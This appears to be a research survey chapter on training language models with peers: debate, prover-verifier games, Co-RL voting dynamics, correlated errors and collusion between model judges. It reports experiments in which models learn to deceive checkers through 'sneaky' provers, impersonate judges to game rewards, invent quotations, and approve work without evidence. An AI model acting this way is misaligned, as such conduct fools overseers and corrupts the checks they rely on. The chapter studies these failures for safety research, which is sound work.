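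The agents' memories changed, but their weights did not. Liu, Yang and colleagues kept the model they trained out of the society to avoid model collapse, the decline that can follow when a model trains on its own output. Stable Alignment is therefore ordinary training on a fixed dataset that frozen models wrote.

#### Results on six benchmarks

People rated the answers from 1 to 10 on the first two benchmarks. The other four measure the percentage of cases in which the model favours the right option. The "best alternative" is the highest score achieved by any of five other ways of training on the same record.

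| Benchmark | Alpaca | Best alternative | Stable Alignment | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH (helpful and harmless answers) | 5.49 | 6.54 | 7.35 | 7.72 |
| HH-Adversarial (the same, with a bad answer added to the prompt) | 2.52 | 6.24 | 8.23 | 8.43 |
| Moral Stories (moral and immoral actions) | 40 | 74 | 78 | 84 |
| MIC (replies that follow moral rules of thumb) | 42 | 67 | 73 | 79 |
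| ETHICS (duties) | 39 | 63 | 65 | 76 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 38 | 53 | 60 |

In the human ratings, the method's largest lead over the alternatives is on HH-Adversarial. The realignment stage alone raised that score from 6.59 to 8.23. But that stage also trains the model on the same kind of prompts, with a bad answer included, so the result may not carry over to other attacks.

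The alternatives used the same record, so the table compares training methods and doesn't show whether a society is needed. A run with data from a single-agent simulation tests that better. The model's HH rating still rose to 7.22, a gain 93% as large as with the full society. On a test of resistance to toxic prompts, where higher is better, Alpaca scored 10.6, the single-agent version 11.5 and the full version 13.7. The other agents therefore seem to have helped little on ordinary questions and much more on toxic prompts.

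Liu, Yang and colleagues note that their simulation treats social norms as fixed, uses mainly English, and may reflect mainstream opinion because the agents run on widely available models. It also covers only single question-and-answer exchanges.

#### Later work on social training

*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, a 2024 survey, describes an extension to longer conversations, in which agents with different social roles learn to reach goals. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024) uses one model instead of a society. The model imagines what would happen if it followed a user's instruction, playing all the people affected, and a summary of the scene then guides its answer. Because it plays every part itself, the model can't learn of objections it wouldn't have thought of.

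WaltzRL, from *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), is closer to peer training because the model that answers and the model that comments both learn. They are trained toward a shared goal of answering safely without refusing harmless requests.

### Prover-verifier games

A model can also become more trustworthy by making its work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could judge. Both came from the GPT-4 family. In the main example, pretraining the verifier had used a thousandth as much computation as pretraining the prover.

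In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using an answer key and solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the now fixed verifier. Half the time, the prover's prompt tells it to be helpful, and it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. The other half, the prompt tells it to be sneaky, and it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing. The sneaky solutions become training examples for the next verifier.

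If s is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for the batch, the rewards are as follows:

| Solution | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, s above 0 | s | −s |
| Wrong, s above 0 | −s | s |
| Correct or wrong, s at or below 0 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover gets −0.5 for a wrong but slightly convincing solution (s = 0.5) and −1 for a correct solution that the verifier doubts. This ordering seems backwards, but training went less well with a gated reward, which counted the verifier's score only when the solution's correctness matched the prover's role. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that, with the gated reward, the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

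The prover and verifier in this game take turns training, and both restart from their original weights in each round. Only the collection of solutions carries over. The verifier's examples come from the prover, but are labeled using the answer key, much as in *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative version of GRPO.

#### Accuracy and human checking

Kirchner and colleagues asked contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds. A prover trained only for correct answers became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. The contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. After the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct, but less often correct than those of the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

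They may have overestimated it because, as they point out, they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes over the rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The game therefore produces a single model that is easier to check under one prompt and better at deceiving people under another.

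Training became unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover. When the two were the same size, later rounds didn't make the verifier harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. A peer of equal ability might therefore be a poor verifier, though Kirchner and colleagues didn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

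*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a fixed solver to find the answer and trains a second model to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. This kept the solver's accuracy and seemed to make the solutions clearer, but no one has yet tested how well people can check them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes Self-Proving Models, a 2025 method in which only the prover learns. The verifier is a fixed, handwritten procedure that questions the model about each answer.

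### Debate as a training game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One wins and the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves.

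The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory. A judge who can check a single short proof can settle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and is probably much larger, because the judge has to follow only one disputed line of argument instead of the whole solution. In a first experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy with six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%.

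In this game, only the debaters learn. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early exception, in which Anthropic trained a judge as well as debaters. The judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78%, but later researchers didn't consider the increase significant.

#### Debaters with assigned sides

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), two copies of a Llama-3-8B model debated questions about short stories. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts and then left unchanged. It could read only the passages that the debaters quoted.

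Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, brought no such improvement. But showing the judge two independent arguments, one for each answer, closed most of the gap between debate and a single persuader. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge seeing arguments for both answers, rather than from the debaters' replies to each other.

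The experiment also doesn't show that debate makes models honest. In every debate, one copy had to defend the wrong answer, and training rewarded it for doing so convincingly.

#### A proposer and a critic

In more recent experiments, one debater solves a problem and the other criticises the solution. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B this way on competition mathematics, with Llama 3.1 8B as a fixed judge (*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*). The solutions became more accurate, and improved more than when the judge saw no criticism. But the critic also learned to condemn every solution in emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. With two rounds of criticism, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

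The solver can keep improving under such a judge because its update compares solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get a higher reward on average. But these results come from one training run per setting.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both solver and critic, and a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

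Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Well before halfway through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, such as remarks on how convincing the solution was. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on true answers. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which, as with Co-RL, matters more than the 2-point gain when there is no answer key.

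The stability may come partly from slower training of the solver. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so it might have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses. They didn't report a run without a critic at the lower rate.

Their critic had the same tendency as Wells and colleagues' critic. In early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 50–150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver and critic share weights, so the training that made the answers more accurate also taught the same model to mislead the judge.

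Preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than runs without a critic, which suggests that the critic has to learn along with the solver. The result doesn't show that the critic needs its own weights. A critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate without training and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

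A model may also be a poor substitute for a human judge. Experiments with weak model judges could underestimate how much debate would help people, given the result reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

#### When the judge learns too

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator with separate weights to test a 2025 proposal for dealing with arguments that have a flaw hidden in a step too hard to check. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the one where it predicts the estimator's error is largest and breaks it down further. A stronger model checks the last claim.

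The estimator's penalty is (y − p)², where p is its probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false, and in a sample debate the trained estimator stayed close to 0.5. Its accuracy stayed around 60% during training, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better than the original 1-billion-parameter ones.

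Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee that models can learn the intended behaviour. But the prover's outputs hardly changed from the starting model's, the runs lasted only about 100 updates, and the final checks were noisy. The experiment shows that this setup failed to train the models, but not what a prover and estimator would do if they did learn.

### Can peers teach values?

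Liu, Yang and colleagues give the main argument for a society of peers. People learn norms by acting, seeing how others react and adjusting, while language models learn in isolation and often fall back on stock refusals. A rule or a set of good examples can't show a model how others would take its answer. For example, if a user asks how to tell a friend that their business plan is bad, rules in favour of honesty and kindness don't settle the wording, but a peer can point out that a draft sounds contemptuous.

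Stable Alignment doesn't test this argument directly, because no agent in the society ever responded to the learning model. That model was trained on other agents' mistakes and the responses to them. WaltzRL comes closer, since its critic comments on the learning model's own answers.

The main objection is that peers can pass on only the standards they already have. In mathematics, a group can do better than its members because wrong answers tend to differ while right ones match. There is less reason to expect this with values. If two of three models approve of flattering users, a vote will teach the third to flatter them too. Once all three approve of flattery, their feedback won't correct it. Screening the comments might not keep bad standards out, since models can pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits.

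Training a model on its own judgments can go wrong even when the question has a right answer. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that, without a reference answer, such a model learns to be convincing instead of correct.

The objection is stronger against using peers to set standards than against using them to help apply standards. A model may treat breaking promises as wrong and still overlook that following its advice would break one. A peer that notices this improves the answer without adding a new value. But someone outside the group still has to choose the standard and keep it in place, and there are at least three ways to try.

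A fixed written standard probably has to help determine the reward, for example as the judge's criteria, because putting it in a learning peer's prompt isn't enough. In Stable Alignment, Liu, Yang and colleagues told the raters that a good answer is harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, but they didn't try leaving these instructions out, so their effect is unknown. Kenton and colleagues tested instructions more directly. They told one version of the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both nitpicked in the same way, because both got more reward when the solver lost. Instructions to give wrong answers also wore off when correct answers got more reward.

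Human-labelled samples are another option. Fine-tuning on human verdicts made Arnesen and colleagues' judge more accurate and better at estimating its own confidence. The prover-verifier game uses known answers in every round. Both cases involve questions with one right answer, whereas people often disagree about how a model should behave, so the choice of who does the labelling would affect the result. (Peer prediction could in theory reward truthful reports without labels, but truthfulness is only one of the values at stake.)

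The third is to freeze one member, usually the judge. Its standards then can't shift with the other models', but its weaknesses also remain, and the other models have the whole run to find them. The solver without a critic found them in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, and the critic found them in Wells and colleagues'. A learning critic and a word limit held this off in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find flattering or merely plausible arguments much harder to resist when there is no objective answer.

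None of these experiments trains a whole cohort on questions of value, once with an anchor and once without, and has people compare the results.

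## How a cohort settles on shared mistakes

Peers can also reinforce each other's mistakes on questions that have a right answer. If two models both answer that a graph with two vertical asymptotes has only one, each model's vote rewards the other for the wrong answer. Both become more consistent and their rewards rise. Without a task signal, this looks the same as progress. Yang and colleagues worked out when this should happen in Co-RL, where each model's majority vote serves as the other's answer key.

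### When two models pull each other right or wrong

Their analysis follows a single problem with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Let p be the probability that a model gives the right one. When the model trains on its own vote, p changes at an average rate proportional to

p(1 − p) × average of (s if the majority is right, −s if it is wrong)

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of responses. If p starts above 0.5, the majority is usually right and p rises towards 1. If p starts below 0.5, it falls towards 0. Either way, the model moves towards the answer it already favours.

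When models A and B supply each other's keys, the rates are

rate for A = q(p_A) × (2V(p_B) − 1)

rate for B = q(p_B) × (2V(p_A) − 1)

Here V(p) is the probability that a model at p votes correctly, so the second factor is positive when the peer is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. The first factor, q, is always positive and largest at 0.5. The peer's vote therefore sets the direction in which a model moves, and an unsure model moves faster than a nearly certain one.

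Yang and colleagues prove that both models end up right if p_A + p_B is more than 1, and both end up wrong if the sum is less than 1. In their example, one model starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.2 on half of the problems, and these values are reversed on the other half. Each model would end up right on half of the problems if it trained on its own votes, but on all of them if the two trained on each other's votes. With 12 responses per model, the model at 0.2 at first rises about 2.8 times as fast as the model at 0.9 falls. It passes 0.5 while the other model is still above 0.5, and from then on both rise.

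The theorem also implies that a weaker peer can make a model end up wrong. A model at 0.6 would end up right if it trained alone, but with a peer at 0.3 the sum is only 0.9, so both end up wrong. The weaker model's vote is wrong 92% of the time, while the better model's vote is right only 75% of the time, so the better model at first falls about twice as fast as the weaker one rises.

| Starting probabilities | Each trains on its own votes | Each trains on the other's votes |
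|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | One right, one wrong | Both right |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |

If the two starting probabilities were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average accuracy would be 50% with either method. Self-training would leave both models right on a quarter of the problems, exactly one right on half, and neither right on a quarter. Co-RL would leave both right on half and both wrong on the other half. Co-RL does better only if the model with the stronger preference is usually the one that is right.

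### When there are many wrong answers

The theorem depends on several simplifications. It treats a single problem in isolation, although Wilson and colleagues found that most of a model's change on a problem comes from the rest of the batch. It follows average updates in very small steps, gives both models the same learning rate, and leaves out GRPO's clipping and KL penalty.

The theorem's most important simplification is that it treats all wrong answers as the same, so two wrong responses always match, as they would on a yes-or-no question. If two models each answer a maths problem correctly 40% of the time, the theorem predicts that both will end up wrong. This prediction holds if they favour the same wrong answer.

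But suppose that one favours 15 and the other favours 20. When the first model votes for 15, none of the second model's responses match, so the second model doesn't change. About a quarter of the time, a vote of 12 responses is right, and then the second model moves towards the right answer. The second model's votes affect the first in the same way, so both models should end up right even though both started below 0.5.

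*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that a model trained on its own votes converges on whichever answer was most common at the start, regardless of the number of possible answers. The proof assumes that this answer stays the most common and that each update makes it more likely. A model that initially gives the right answer 30% of the time, and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, would therefore converge on the right answer.

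### How self-rewarding training collapses

In the cases described so far, a model at worst never solves a problem it was already likely to get wrong. In practice, self-rewarding training can also make a model lose abilities it had. Yang and colleagues found that TTRL collapsed late in training on Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama model ended about 22 points behind its Co-RL version on MATH-500.

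The rise and fall is common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports it for five self-rewarding methods, tested mainly on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with about 17,000 problems. With majority voting, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Co-RL's text models made only two passes through a different set of problems, so a pair of models might also collapse in a longer run.

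In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes, with and without the wrong ones, to find out why this kind of training collapses. With all the votes, accuracy rose and then dropped sharply, and the votes became less accurate before the drop. When the researchers used an answer key to remove the problems with wrong votes, training stayed stable, which is good evidence that wrong votes caused the collapse.

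Wrong votes don't always do this much damage. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes a run on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial votes were wrong. The model gave its wrong answers more consistently, but its scores on two other sets of competition problems improved. In related 600-step runs on ordinary problems, the model never collapsed when trained on 32 or 128 problems but always did when trained on 512 or more.

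The paper's explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of 0.057 from its starting point, and the model trained on 512 had about twice that. This gap is small given how much the outcomes differed, so something else may be involved. Still, the results suggest that self-rewarding training is safer on a small set of problems, which is how Zuo and colleagues used TTRL on AIME.

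### Does disagreement help?

A more varied cohort should do better if shared mistakes are the danger. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the two models' majority votes agreed at the end of training, averaging the results over four models.

| Training | Final agreement |
|---|---|
| TTRL (the model is its own peer) | 100% |
| Co-RL, same family | 79.8% |
| Co-RL, different families | 68.4% |
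| Co-RL+, different families and reworded problems | 60.4% |

The average benchmark score rose from 47.9% with TTRL to 49.8% with Co-RL+. Across the twelve Co-RL runs (four models, each with three kinds of training), those with less agreement tended to gain more over TTRL (correlation 0.88).

This link is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. Each model has only three runs, and the runs differ in more than agreement. The reworded problems are about twice as long as the originals and usually have a concrete setting, which could be useful practice in itself. A peer from another family may also know different things.

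Agreement isn't bad in itself, since two perfect models would agree on everything. Two models can also disagree because one of them is weak. The final figures show how far these runs were from the theorem's outcome, in which the two models eventually agree on every problem. Each model trained on each problem only twice.

### How independent are models' mistakes?

RLCCF, in which all the models vote on a shared key, depends on the models making different mistakes. To explain why it works, Yuan and colleagues treat each model's answers as scattered around the truth plus a bias. They assume that the biases are independent and average to zero, because the models come from different developers and have different architectures and training data. Under this assumption, the average bias shrinks to zero as the cohort grows. But if the biases have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over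 n models is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

where σ² is the variance of one model's bias. However many models join, this never falls below ρσ².

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use the same reasoning to calculate how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

One study had ten judges pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. The judges were five small open models, each used with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that figure above 4.8. The figure doesn't predict how accurate the judges' vote will be.

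Stronger models shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated among frontier models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Yuan and colleagues' argument, which relies on the models having different developers, therefore looks doubtful, at least for strong models.

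*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two collections of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one collection (33% by chance) and 42% on the other (13% by chance). Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Errors in the answer keys might explain part of the overlap among accurate models, because those models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

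With images, the correlation was 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them, and 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters (*Hidden Clones*, 2026). *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that when errors are positively correlated, even a very large committee keeps making some mistakes.

A vote among models can be less accurate than the best model in it. On questions about Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026).

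#### Maths answers overlap less

Multiple-choice questions make matching mistakes likely because they offer only a few wrong options, some of which may be especially tempting. Maths problems with open answers don't limit the wrong answers in this way. Yang and colleagues tested pairs of untrained models on 500 MATH problems, with one response per model. The last column is the ratio of two of their figures.

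| Qwen2.5-7B paired with | Exactly one model right | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, with new random samples | 19.0% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.2% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.4% | 6% |

So the theorem's assumption that wrong answers always match is far too pessimistic for these problems. Majority votes probably match more often than single responses, though, because voting removes the rarer answers. Even models from different families tended to fail on the same problems. Cohen's kappa for this overlap was between 0.31 and 0.42 for these pairs, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap.

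#### Open-ended writing

Similarity between models' answers is harder to interpret when a question has no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claims that different language models write much the same things. In its best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and nearly all of them compared time to a river or a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, but the other responses used many different images, and time was one of the least varied of twelve topics. They found that 20–32% of response pairs with different ideas still counted as similar by the original standard because they answered the same prompt. The original pairs met that standard two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is probably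 real. If peers judged such writing, their agreement could reflect a shared habit more than quality.

### When agents copy one another's skills

Copying can narrow a group's ideas even without training. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) gave groups of five agents an instruction-following task. Each agent kept skill files, written procedures it could read while working. In each of 49 rounds, it could revise a skill, test one, copy a peer's, or leave its files alone. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, whose weights never changed, so this isn't peer training in the strict sense.

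The researchers traced each agent's final skill back to the first revision from which it descended. Groups that could copy ended up with fewer lines of descent than groups whose agents worked alone:

| Model | Agents worked alone | Agents could copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.83 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 | 2.33 |

Groups that could copy were not clearly more or less accurate than groups that couldn't when both had used the same number of tokens. But copying let GPT-OSS groups reuse one discovery and use about a third fewer tokens.

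A simpler experiment shows why copying can hurt a group. Ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with different average payoffs. In 93.2% of comparable cases, when a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied a peer's choice, that choice was better than the best option the agent had found on its own. However, groups that could copy tried fewer options and earned 20.7% less total reward than agents working alone. Copying was usually sensible for the individual agent, but it left fewer agents looking for something better.

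Forcing agents to try something new in 15% of rounds increased variety but didn't reliably make copying better than working alone. A hand-written rule for when and whom to copy did make it reliably better, so the useful information was available and the models were using it badly.

The timing of copying also mattered in the skills experiment. When each GLM agent could copy exactly four times, spreading the copies over the run gave a final accuracy 2.42 points higher than copying only in the first ten rounds. By copying later, agents were more likely to find skills their peers had already improved. Anil and colleagues let networks train separately before codistillation for a similar reason.

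### Choosing peers that make different mistakes

Pairing models from different families is the simplest remedy, and Yang and colleagues' results support it for small models on maths. But whether two models share a family doesn't reliably predict how correlated their errors will be. On one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, judges from the same family had slightly less correlated errors than judges from different families, while on another their errors were clearly more correlated.

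A peer can also make different mistakes simply because it is weaker. The errors of frontier judges and small open judges had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok on their own. In training, a weak peer could pull a better model towards wrong answers, as in the case of 0.6 and 0.3.

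A developer could instead test candidate peers on a few hundred labelled problems before training. The most useful figure would be how often each candidate is right when the first model is wrong. Another useful figure would be how often the two give the same answer when both are wrong. Both figures can change during training, because training on each other's votes can make the models more alike.

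### Rewording the problems

Rewording a problem gives two models, or a single model, different views of it. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang and colleagues compared rewording with ordinary majority voting on a single model, Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Answer key | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the same wording | 79.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Vote on the other wording | 81.2 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

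The gains of 1.4 and 2.1 points are small, and the AIME score fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues consider stability the bigger benefit, since a model has to reach the same wrong answer from two wordings of a question before training reinforces the mistake.

Rewording should help most when the wording caused the mistake. If a model treats every zero of a denominator as a vertical asymptote, it will overlook a cancelling factor whether the problem is about a graph or a chemical reaction. The rewording must also keep the answer the same. Yang and colleagues checked 300 of their reworded problems and found no changed answers, but DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model than the ones in training, had written them.

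### Adding a few true answers

Of these remedies, only true answers can correct a mistake that every model makes. Wang and colleagues tested how much a limited number of true answers would help when a single model trained on its own votes for the remaining problems. Providing true answers for randomly chosen problems didn't prevent collapse, so they looked for the problems where a true answer would change the update most.

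They measure this with the corrective advantage gap. It is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the advantages under the true answer and those under the vote. For 12 responses, the gap works out as follows:

| Responses | Gap |
|---|---|
| The majority is right | 0 |
| Six give the same wrong answer, and the others give various wrong answers | 3.5 |
| Seven give the same wrong answer, and five are right | 6.9 |
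| All 12 give the same wrong answer | 0 |

A label is most valuable when some responses give the right answer but are outvoted. When all the responses give the same wrong answer, the label has no effect, because GRPO has no correct response to reinforce. To fix this kind of mistake, the model would need to see a correct solution, as in Success-Gated Transfer.

Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to estimate the gap in advance from features such as how widely the answers vary and how long the responses are. Their method keeps the votes that are probably right, obtains true answers for the problems with the largest estimated gaps, and skips the rest. With true answers for 20% of the problems, it beat TTRL on mathematics and logic across several models.

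When two models' votes disagree, at least one is wrong, so developers can also use disagreements to choose which problems to label. But if they labeled only those problems, they would never find the mistakes that the models share. Some labels would have to go to problems on which the models agree.

Labels can also help when the developer uses them only for testing. On 200 held-out problems, chance would rarely move a model's measured accuracy by more than about 7 points, so a 20-point drop would be easy to see. The developer could then stop the run and go back to an earlier checkpoint, even if the models' agreement and rewards were still rising.

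## How peers come to reward each other for nothing

Collusion here means that models give each other high rewards that don't depend on the quality of the work, whether or not anything like intent is involved. Models that only share a mistake still base their rewards on the work, because they reward each other for answers they would give anyway.

### A payoff table for two models

Suppose two models, A and B, each write answers and score the other's. Each model's reward is the score it receives. Half of all answers are good. An honest judge scores good answers 1 and bad ones 0, while a lenient judge scores every answer 1. Each cell shows A's average reward, then B's.

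| | B judges honestly | B praises everything |
|---|---|---|
| A judges honestly | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| A praises everything | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each model's reward depends only on how the other scores it. A model therefore neither gains nor loses reward by changing how it scores, so the pair can drift from honest scoring to praising everything, or back. Once both praise everything, each would lose reward if the other returned to honest scoring.

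Rewarding judges for agreement steadily reinforces this drift. Suppose two judges read the same answer and each earns a reward of 1 if their verdicts match. If both judge honestly, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If both always approve, they match every time. If half the answers are good, a judge that returned to honesty alone would match only 50% of the time and so earn less than if it kept approving everything.

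Two judges can come to reward each other for nothing without either planning to. Suppose each gets a reward of 1 when their verdicts match and 0 otherwise. If the first judge approves 80% of answers and the verdicts are independent, the second judge's average reward is 0.8 for approving and 0.2 for rejecting. Training therefore makes the second judge more likely to approve, which raises the first judge's average reward for approving.

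*PROVE* (2026) describes a similar pull in a game where agents should accept work only if they have evidence that it is right. The untrained model solves 86–87% of its tasks, so an agent that accepts everything is usually right, and a careful agent mostly gets feedback that it was wrong. Agents that learn from this feedback through private notes, with their weights fixed, drift towards accepting work without evidence. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without evidence.

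The penalty for wrong acceptances has to be large to reverse this. If a right acceptance scores 1 and a refusal scores 0, and 86% of acceptances are right, blind acceptance scores better on average than refusal unless the penalty for a wrong acceptance exceeds 0.86/0.14, or about 6. The necessary penalty also changes as the models improve, and a very large one lets rare failures dominate the training signal.

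### Two versions of CoMAS that failed

The clearest evidence from training comes from CoMAS, in which a critic looks for errors in a solution and a separate scorer rates how serious they are. Xue and colleagues removed each step in turn.

Without the scorer, critics marked each solution correct or incorrect. The solver's reward was the share of critics who approved, and the critics were rewarded for agreeing with one another, as in the matching game above. The average reward started at about 0.8 and climbed towards 1.0 as the models came to approve every solution. In one example, the solver had to find the voltage across a copper strip in a magnetic field. It answered 0.95 volts, which is the field's strength with the unit changed and about 60,000 times too high. Both critics approved, although one first said there was a calculation error before also arriving at 0.95.

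Without the critic, a model scored each solution directly. The average reward again started at about 0.8, but it fell because the judges grew stricter. One judge gave the lowest score to a chemistry solution whose answer was within 1% of the right one. It objected to an approximation that the solution hadn't made and to a missing volume that cancels out. Xue and colleagues describe no reward for strictness, so this change looks like the free drift in the first table.

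The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Single response (%) | Majority vote (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 56.9 | – |
| No critic | 53.4 | 56.2 | Fell from about 0.8 |
| No scorer | 54.1 | 56.6 | Rose towards 1.0 |
| Full CoMAS, two models | 54.5 | 57.8 | – |
| Full CoMAS, four models | 55.7 | 58.9 | About 0.5 |

Both failed versions ended less than a point below the untrained model. With single responses, the drop without a critic comes almost entirely from nine programming problems on HumanEval. So the rewards became useless long before they did much visible harm, at least in a run this short.

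The advantage of the full version is also less clear than it seems. Xue and colleagues say they used two models in this kind of experiment, but they compare the failed versions with the scores of the four-model run. The two-model run beat the untrained model by only 0.3 points with single responses.

#### What the split between solver and critic fixed

The critic gains whatever reward the solver loses, so a critic that approves everything gives all of its reward to the solver, and the two can't both gain from praise. The scorer's reward is flat, so it gains nothing by favoring either of them.

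That leaves the scorer's judgment unprotected. If it gives long solutions higher scores, the solver will learn to write them, and the critic can't prevent this because its objections count only when the scorer accepts them. The version without a critic shows that judges' standards can shift even when no reward favours the shift.

Two rewards that add up to 1 average 0.5 however bad the scores are. Xue and colleagues take the steady average reward of about 0.5 as a sign of healthy training, but a developer watching that average would not notice a biased scorer.

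### Generators and judges that exploit each other

The same problem can arise within a single model. Zhou trained Gemma-3-12B five times on school mathematics without an answer key, with the model judging its own answers. In three of the runs, the share of answers that the judge approved rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy didn't significantly change. The judge approved 54% of wrong answers before training and 75–82% afterwards. The answers also grew longer, and the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%.

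The other two runs showed none of this, so the outcome depends partly on chance. A single run without the problem is therefore weak evidence that a method is safe.

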